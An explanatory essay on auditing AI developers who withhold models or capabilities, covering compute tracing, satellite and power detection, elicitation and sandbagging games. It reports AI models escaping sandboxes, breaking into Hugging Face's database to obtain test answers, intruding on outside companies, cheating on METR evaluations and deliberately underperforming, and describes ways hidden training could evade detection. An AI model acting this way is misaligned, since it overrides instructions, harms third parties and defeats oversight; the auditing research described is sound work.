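# Adversarial auditing of AI systems whose capabilities the developer withholds

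## What developers withhold and what auditors test

An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation, system or process by someone qualified to judge it. Accountants audit company books, and over the past decade researchers, journalists and specialist firms have begun to audit AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of an audit as assurance, which gives outsiders a reason to believe that an organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the standards that apply to it. Auditors test claims, which are statements definite enough to be true or false. A company might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, or that it has no stronger model in-house.

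The terms for the people who do the testing are not settled. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external auditor" for one hired by the organisation under audit and "third-party auditor" for one it does not hire, such as a journalist or non-profit. *AI auditing* (2024) instead uses "external" for auditors who have no contract. For hidden AI systems, the distinction that matters is between the developer, the company or agency that builds the system and makes claims about it, and the auditor, an outside person or body that tests those claims.

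In the simplest audit, the developer supplies a document, such as a safety report, and the auditor checks whether its numbers are consistent and whether the model behaves as described. In an adversarial audit, the auditor tries to disprove the developer's claim and allows for the possibility that the developer may be misleading them. The auditor therefore treats the report as one piece of evidence among others, which may be biased.

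*Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes two audits of hiring software in which the company influenced what was examined. Pymetrics helped to frame its auditors' questions. HireVue commissioned its own audit, controlled the scope, released the results through its public relations channels and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading them. Under either arrangement, an auditor can answer the chosen questions honestly and well but still miss a serious failure.

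Some writers doubt that uninvited testing should be called an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves the word for work with formal access to the system. *Auditing large language models* (2023) defines an adversarial audit as one by independent people without privileged access to code or design documents, and holds that auditing a large language model takes active collaboration from its provider. Outsiders without access often find out little, and *AI auditing* adds that they are vulnerable to corporate retaliation when they publish. But if audits required access, nobody could audit the least forthcoming developers. An auditor with full access can still be trying to catch the developer out, though they may not be able to do so conclusively. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust, and they judge the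 top two not yet feasible, including the one that would rule out material deception by the company.

### Models that stay inside the company

An AI company is most likely to withhold a model that its own staff already use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Models that are later sold usually go through this stage too. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, the company had a model as capable.

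Part of the delay is ordinary engineering. Patel (2026) writes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that a public release requires filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure hosting with cloud partners, and legal review. A model that only the company's researchers use needs none of these.

Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold models. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest labour an AI company employs. A model that can do their work may therefore earn the company more through internal use than through sales, and selling access also gives rivals a strong tool. Patel expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. As progress speeds up, the same few months of delay cover a larger difference in ability, and the work of releasing a model slows the company's own research.

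Fear of the models is another reason to withhold them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and a debate over whether to reserve future models for internal use. Some of the evidence is public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

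OpenAI made two disclosures in July 2026 that give outsiders some information about such models. The first, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. During limited use by staff, the model was told to post some test results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI paused staff access, added monitoring and then restored it.

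A day later OpenAI (2026) disclosed a worse incident, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" escaped their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability. The test ran without the filters that protect the public versions. The models then broke into the production database of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. Within a week OpenAI called the stronger model an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release.

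An auditor who spent that summer testing OpenAI's public products would have learned little about either model. Internal versions can also differ from public ones in more than capability. Stix and colleagues note that companies commonly experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and that outsiders cannot see what permissions an internal system has.

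### Existence, capabilities, training

A developer can withhold information about a system's existence, capabilities, or development, and the auditor's task is different in each case.

The existence of the prototype that broke into Hugging Face's servers was hidden until the public learned of it through the break-in. Before that, outsiders had no name to ask about, no interface to query and no document to check. In such cases auditors have to detect the system from traces that the developer does not control. Here the traces were in Hugging Face's systems, where its security team caught an AI agent and said so publicly. OpenAI identified the agent as its own models the following week.

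When a developer discloses a capability but withholds the details, an auditor knows there is something to test. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. The companies withheld the methods and the exact timeline, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. To test that claim, an auditor would need the attack or the model that found it. Even with the model, a failed test would be inconclusive, because the model may lack the ability, may have been given the wrong prompt, or may be deliberately underperforming.

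Outsiders can see the least evidence about training. OpenAI described the prototype as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026). That may be true, but Hugging Face could not confirm it even by studying every command the models ran on its servers, because the proof would be in OpenAI's records of the computing power it used.

### Denial, silence and refusal

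The manner of withholding matters as much as the object. Denial gives an auditor the most to work with. On 28 July 2026 OpenAI stated that no model it planned to release soon had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. That is a flat assertion, and one log entry to the contrary would sink it. In the same update the company wrote that, on its review so far, it had "not identified any other activity" of comparable severity. This sentence describes the state of a review, and it would remain true if a second break-in came to light the next day. Nothing suggests that either statement was wrong. They differ in what could count against them, and an auditor facing a denial does well to read the verb first. (OpenAI also brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.)

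When a developer leaves something out, critics have no statement to refute. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI disclosed the GitHub episode at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, it had celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning the misbehaviour. Every statement in that announcement may have been true, so a critic would have to show that it should have included the episode. What anyone may infer from the omission depends on what the company normally reports.

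Refusing to confirm or deny is more deliberate and has a legal history. In the 1970s, word leaked of a secret CIA project involving the ship *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and a journalist requested the records. The CIA, which had classified the project's existence, replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" having any such information, according to the US National Archives' information office, OGIS (2024). Americans still call this a Glomar response.

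The reply is the same whether or not the records exist, so the requester learns nothing from it. The requester can still challenge the ground for refusing, which is that a plain yes or no would itself do harm, but does so at a serious disadvantage. According to the Department of Justice's summary of *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. DOJ* (2025), a US appeals court held that agencies need not search their files before answering this way, because reporting the outcome of a search would reveal what the response protects.

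Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, was using an Anthropic model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. A refusal to comment shows that the question reached someone, whereas a missing reply may mean only that nobody read it, though the two look alike to a reader.

### Access, correctness and completeness

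*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds of access a developer can give an auditor. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer can. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), watch its internal activity, and train it further to see whether dormant abilities surface. Outside-the-box access covers material such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues would add interviews with staff and records of how the company allocates its computing power.

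At the start of 2024, outside tests of the leading proprietary models had, as far as the public knew, been mostly black-box. Casper and colleagues explained why black-box tests are not enough. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Queries cannot separate a model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from a filter while the model still has the ability. A developer who knows the test questions can also fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

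All these terms apply only when the developer has handed something over, and an auditor with perfect access to one model learns nothing about the next. Nuclear inspectors met the same problem decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, asks whether a state's declarations are correct, meaning that what it declared is true, and whether they are complete, meaning that it declared everything it should have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI.

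For twenty years, the International Atomic Energy Agency in practice checked only whether states' declarations were correct, by inspecting declared material at declared sites. Negotiators had rejected a proposal to limit inspectors to what states reported when they drafted the agency's standard agreement. After Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991, the agency's board concluded that existing agreements already required the agency to look for what states had left out.

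An AI auditor with full white-box access to one model can check every claim about that model and still not know whether the company runs another. Finding one undeclared system would disprove a developer's claim to have declared them all, but no number of clean inspections can prove it. Testing that claim also requires a list of what the developer ought to declare. A state under full safeguards must account to the International Atomic Energy Agency for all its nuclear material. AI companies have no comparable duty to the public, and Transformer reported that the US state laws that address internal use require little more than a description of how the company manages the risk.

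### Why secrecy has a case

Developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors among those who might try to steal them, and each additional person with white-box access is another possible leak. Training methods are trade secrets. Some information is dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and that publishing how safeguards work can help people break them. National security may also mean that the company doesn't make the decision alone. Before their cryptography announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

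The case for challenging developers is as strong as the case for letting them withhold information. The people deciding what to reveal have a financial stake in the decision, and safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The risk falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in the experiment that reached its servers. Patel adds that a company that does not trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor, and would bar that use until the model had been publicly available for 90 days. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of the point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Companies already routinely submit to confidential scrutiny by financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

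These reasons for secrecy justify withholding different things. Fear of theft justifies guarding a model's weights but is a weak reason to hide that the model exists. Trade secrecy covers the training recipe but hardly covers an attack on a third party. Dangerous knowledge is a harder case. Attackers who learn only that a cipher has a flaw know it is worth looking for, and an auditor would need to see the attack itself to check the companies' assurance about cryptography. National security can justify concealing even whether something exists, as the CIA's answer did. So the developer often decides which models to name, which results to report and who may look, sometimes for reasons that a fair-minded critic would accept. That leaves the question of which of the developer's claims an outsider can still prove false.

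## Detecting a system the developer has not acknowledged

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to house them and as much electricity as a town. Developers buy or rent most of this from other companies, and those companies file accounts, apply for permits and put up buildings that are visible in satellite images. An auditor who suspects an unannounced system can start with these records and images, which exist whether or not the developer has acknowledged the system.

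### Chip purchases

Sales of AI chips are fairly easy to follow because very few firms can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Epoch AI, a research group that measures the inputs to AI, estimates who owns the chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It starts with the chipmakers' sales and divides the total among buyers, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It estimates that five US companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns about a quarter, the equivalent of roughly 5 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip that analysts treat as a unit of computing power.

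Koopmanschap and Barten used this data to estimate how much a search could miss. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company. (The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Google's 5 million make up a quarter of the total.) Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could trace much of that remainder too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is high, since the biggest known AI data centre by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

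Smuggling adds to the uncertainty because the Chinese total leaves out chips that entered the country illegally. One estimate cited by Epoch AI puts the number of smuggled chips above 100,000 in 2024.

Chip ownership data is of limited use to an auditor of a particular developer, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the best-known unreleased models, barely appear in it because they rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* is more useful to an auditor because it estimates how much computing power each large developer uses. A developer that uses far more than its announced models could plausibly need may be running an unacknowledged system, but experiments, failed training runs and ordinary customer traffic also use chips.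 Outsiders also often cannot match hardware to models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

### Buildings, permits and suppliers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centres. After the *New York Times* reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, spotted a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They generally look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation. A warehouse might have one of these, but rarely all of them.

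An auditor can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its number of chips from its power. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. Their model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and a permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside to count, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

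Local permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application may list the generators, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner. Suppliers also publish details without the AI developer having to disclose anything. Crusoe, a data-centre company, gave the power capacity and chip count of OpenAI's Abilene site in its annual impact report, and a construction firm discussed its work on a Meta site in Louisiana. But many local governments do not put permits online, and a permit describes what a builder planned, which may differ from what it built.

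This evidence can establish that a building exists, how much power it can use and who owns the chips inside, but not what models run on them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Deals between AI companies and their cloud providers are often secret, and the roof looks the same whether the chips below are answering search queries or training an unannounced model.

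### Power, and the problem of small sites

A data centre draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. With a utility's cooperation, an auditor could search billing records for this pattern. Many other customers share it, including smelters, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines, of which US officials have identified 137. A developer can also stay out of the records by generating electricity on site.

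Every one of these signals fades as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten work through three sizes:

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Steady power draw | Cooling equipment outside | How it compares with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd for a building of about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
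| 100 | 100 kW | A few condensers on a 12-metre container | Like packaged air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings have |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. They therefore conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes intractable as the threshold falls. If someone is hiding them, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure is based on that single open-source study, as they acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better.

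The threshold matters because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous model needs. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor any cluster of 16 or more H100s, about 1/600 the size of the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find.

An auditor who can meter the power supply of a known site learns much more. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls in step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. However, the auditor needs permission to install the meter, and it detects only the rhythm, which some other workloads share. Since frontier developers are expected to be training models,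 the meter would be most useful at a site that the developer says it uses only to run finished models.

### Victims

The traces discussed so far concern a developer's capacity to build a system, whereas harm to an outsider shows what a system did. The public learned more about OpenAI's unreleased prototype from the break-in at Hugging Face than it could have from any count of chips.

Victims do not always notice when an AI system breaks in. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, report that Anthropic went back through its records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly connected the models' test environment to the internet. The models took data from one company and left malicious software at another, and nobody detected either break-in at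 the time. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the incidents only because the AI companies chose to disclose them. That is true of Anthropic's incidents, but Hugging Face had already announced its intrusion when OpenAI came forward.

A victim's logs also do not show who the attacker is. Until OpenAI said the models were its own, Hugging Face's evidence was equally consistent with a criminal using a public model. A withheld system that never escapes, or that its developer uses only to write research code, has no victims to report it.

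### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips repeatedly process some data and then pool their corrections to the model. Such frequent pooling requires very fast connections, which is the main reason developers put the chips in one place. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer before pooling. When volunteers and companies trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, the groups pooled their corrections only once every 38 minutes.

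*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how someone could split one large training run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only a modest job. This would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. Splitting a run across sites can also hide it from satellites. A run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents fills a 100-megawatt site that any search would find, but twenty sites of 5,000 would draw about 5 megawatts each, making them smaller than any site Clymer's program found. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying less on searching for secret data centres.

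Estimates differ on how soon this will become a practical problem. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models of the day. Their computing was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because hobbyists and start-ups will struggle to gather enough chips. Splitting the work also wastes computing. Using eight groups of chips instead of one has about the same effect as cutting the computing by a third, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that frontier training could become harder to detect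 physically within a decade.

These forecasts concern somewhat different groups. Epoch AI mostly asks whether outsiders could pool enough spare chips to rival the big companies, and concludes that the big companies have little reason to train this way because they can afford efficient data centres. A government or company trying to evade monitoring already has the chips and may accept the inefficiency.

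Large developers can also use the technique legitimately to join up their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training one model across distant sites with less bandwidth. An auditor could still find every site, but the size of one site would no longer limit the size of the model. Estimating 200 megawatts at one site would therefore tell the auditor little about the largest training run its owner could carry out.

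### What an empty search is worth

Suppose an auditor follows all these traces and finds nothing. How far that should lower their suspicion depends on two numbers. Let p be the probability, judged before the search, that the system exists, and let d be the probability that the search would have found it if it did. The search can come up empty because the system exists and the auditor missed it, which has probability p(1−d), or because there is no system, which has probability 1−p. The chance that the system exists after all is the first of these as a share of the two together:

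p(1−d) / (p(1−d) + 1−p)

An auditor might start with a 30% probability that the developer has an unacknowledged system, then search for it and find nothing. If the search had an 80% chance of finding such a system, the probability falls to about 8% (0.06/0.76). If it had only a 20% chance, the probability falls to about 26% (0.24/0.94), so the auditor has learned little. Getting from 30% down to 1% would take a search that catches nearly 98% of such systems. These figures assume that the search never finds a system that isn't there, but a false-alarm rate of 1% barely changes them.

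| Probability before the search (p) | After, if d = 0.2 | After, if d = 0.46 | After, if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 19% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 45% | 23% |

The middle column uses the best public estimate of the share of the world's AI hardware that an outside search can find. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote in July 2026, Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the 20.2 million chips. By 3 December, its catalogue covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. With p at 0.3, the final probability ranges from 8% to 23% across that interval.

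Coverage is only a rough proxy for d. It understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI has focused on large, recent sites and has tripled its coverage with more work. It also overstates the chance of finding a hidden site, because the catalogue consists mostly of sites whose owners made little effort to conceal them. Concealment can make a large difference. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, the best evasion tactic hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, although a full day of metering still caught at least 87% of such runs.

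d also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Satellite images might have a good chance of revealing an undeclared building, but they have almost no chance of revealing an undeclared model inside a known one, so finding nothing barely changes p. For an established AI company, an undeclared model in a known building is the more likely case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accordingly treats accounting for the use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks, and gives satellite images only a supporting role.

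Combining searches helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent searches that each have a 50% chance of finding a system would together miss only a quarter of systems. But a small site is hard to find in both satellite images and electricity records, so those two searches would tend to miss the same sites.

The prior, p, is harder to estimate. It is close to 1 for the claim that a frontier developer has some unreleased model, but lower for a specific claim, such as that the company has a model trained with ten times the computing power of its best public one. An auditor can reason from the company's spare computing power, its past disclosures and what it would gain from secrecy. But there is no list of undeclared systems from which to take a base rate, and the known cases are a biased sample because they include only systems that became public. Two auditors who start at 10% and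 60%, run the same search with d at 0.8 and find nothing will finish at 2% and 23%. They would do better to publish d, which they are qualified to judge, with their reasoning, and let readers supply their own p.

### How nuclear inspectors learned to look

In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency had to reconsider what its clean inspections in Iraq had shown. Before the Gulf War, its inspectors had regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in order, while Iraq worked secretly elsewhere on the same site. In the terms above, d for undeclared work was close to zero, so the clean inspections were almost no evidence that the rest of the programme was peaceful.

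The agency set about raising d. Its inspectors began taking swipe samples, which pick up microscopic particles of nuclear material from surfaces. In 1992 such samples, along with other measurements, indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement. States that adopt it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment, and must give inspectors access to places where they have declared no nuclear material.

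AI chips are fairly comparable to enriched uranium, since both are scarce and come from a handful of plants. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began.

The comparison with nuclear inspections fails for AI models. Uranium particles can linger for years, and a laboratory can tell from them how far someone enriched the material. A cluster that finishes training a secret model in March and serves ordinary customers in April leaves no such residue, and the model's weights can leave the building on a disk. Secret enrichment also breaks a state's safeguards agreement, whereas training a model in private is normal business. A developer can also create a new system without a big training run by training a declared model a little further, which may give it new abilities for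 a small fraction of the computing. One of the draft treaties in Koopmanschap and Barten's review sets a separate limit on such further training, at a tenth of its limit for training a model from scratch.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that nuclear inspectors can treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, because the state has agreed to inspections. AI auditors usually can't draw the same conclusion, because a developer that turns away an uninvited auditor has usually broken no agreement. Records of which jobs ran on which chips would settle whether an unacknowledged system exists, but they stay with the company unless an employee comes forward or a law requires the company to report them.

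## Testing a claim that a model lacks a capability

Even when outsiders know that a system exists, its developer can understate what it can do, for instance by stating in a safety report that the model cannot replace the company's own researchers. Auditors find such denials harder to confirm than any other claim about a model's abilities. A model that breaks into a test server has the ability to do so, unless it succeeded by luck or by cheating, but after a thousand failures the auditor knows only that the model fails under the conditions they tried. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

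If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n. After 100 failures, the success rate could plausibly still be as high as 3%, which would let an attacker succeed about once in 33 tries on average. More attempts lower the bound, but it applies only to the prompt, tools and budget that the auditor used.

Repeating a test does not help if the model is deliberately holding back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an agent that draws fine distinctions can imitate one that draws coarser ones, but not vice versa, just as a chess champion can play like a beginner. In the proof, each agent sorts its inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The finer agent can ignore some of the differences it sees and answer as the coarser agent would. The coarser agent must give the same answer to any two inputs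 it cannot distinguish, so a tester who can distinguish them will catch it. Questions and answers can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but they cannot show that it doesn't unless the model cooperates. No amount of prompting exposes an exact imitation of a weaker model, although a more discerning tester may catch an imperfect one. The proof does not show whether a real model could work out the imitation, and it assumes that the model remembers nothing between questions.

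### Elicitation, step by step

A model may be able to do more than it has shown, so auditors try to bring out the most it can do with prompts, tools or further training, a process called elicitation. If a developer denies that its model can hack, an auditor might start by asking the model to break into a practice server, then reword the request, add worked examples and let the model try many times.

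Next, the auditor gives the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to improve the scaffold on a separate set of practice tasks, starting with the most important causes of failure. Evaluators may fix spurious failures, such as a tool that crashes, even during the final test. They should work hard to fix real weaknesses during practice but leave any that remain when the final test begins, because fixing them then would tune the system to that test.

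The model also needs enough computing power to finish. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes how the institute reran its tests with larger budgets of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Models completed about 8% of its hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed one exercise, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight budget cuts off the hardest ones first and makes the model look weakest where its ability would matter most.

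A model can also score low because it refuses tasks it could do. The developer can solve this by giving the auditor a helpful-only version of the model.

The last step is to train the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt (2024) hid abilities in models so that they appeared only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover them without it. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task often restored an ability in full. Without demonstrations, rewarding the model for better results still often worked. But further training may be unreliable when the hidden ability exceeds anything a human can demonstrate.

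Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives other reasons why training might miss an ability. An auditor who has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five cannot rule out that the model is holding back on one of the others. The best strategy for a model may also differ from the one a person would demonstrate, and graders cannot reward a better answer if they don't recognise it as better.

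After all this, the auditor has a score for each method and takes the best as the estimate. If the scores are s₁ to sₖ and the model's real ability is C, then

C ≥ max(s₁, …, sₖ)

Adding a method can raise the right-hand side but never lower it, and an auditor cannot tell from the scores how far below C it still is. Further training complicates this because it can teach a model a new ability as well as bring out one it already had.

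### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

In 2025 OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone train it further. The company therefore trained the model as an attacker might, to see whether it would cross the "High" danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework for biological and chemical weapons or for hacking. METR reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published review, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days.

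METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned the elicitation steps above. METR asked how scores changed with computing power, and OpenAI published this for one evaluation. METR also asked for refusal rates before and after the training, so that readers could distinguish refusals from inability. Another request was for training data closer to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, and OpenAI added a set of protocols with deliberate errors to the training. ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten experts.

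OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight, and considered an urgent recommendation about the criteria for "High" only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Without the thresholds, an outsider cannot check a claim that the model stayed below "High", however good the elicitation was. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between a draft of the company's paper and the published version because it treats drafts as confidential. METR said the removal did not change its conclusions.

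The review improved OpenAI's tests before the release, which an uninvited auditor could not have done. But METR examined the testing method and did not run its own attack on the model, so the review could not show whether a different team would have gotten a higher score from the model.

### When the model cheats

The estimate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success. In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had access to the final model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning.

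GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
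| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and even the standard estimate's interval extends well past that limit.

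The standard rule of counting cheating as failure favours a developer who denies that its model has a capability, because a model that copies the answer may still have been able to solve the task. Counting the attempt as a success, however, overstates the model's engineering skill. If the denial concerns hacking, finding a hole in the test environment is itself evidence against the denial. An auditor therefore has to settle what the claim covers before choosing a rule. Publishing all three results, as METR did, lets readers disagree with that choice.

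METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A game with planted sandbaggers

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see. Sandbagging, or performing below one's real ability on a test, is harder to detect because it leaves only wrong answers, which honest models also produce. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sandbagging models from honest ones. The researchers came mostly from AISI and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and borrowed the format from an earlier game in which teams searched a model for a secret objective.

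A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged by imitating a smaller model unless a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. Cedar did this on a broad range of tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. The red team could use the trigger to confirm that the abilities were still there. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to provoke false alarms. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages. Yew was an ordinary small model padded with layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger.

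A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could read the models' answers, try prompts and inspect internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The percentages below are the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated them, because winning required at least 90% on a sandbagger and at most 50% on a benign model.

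| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

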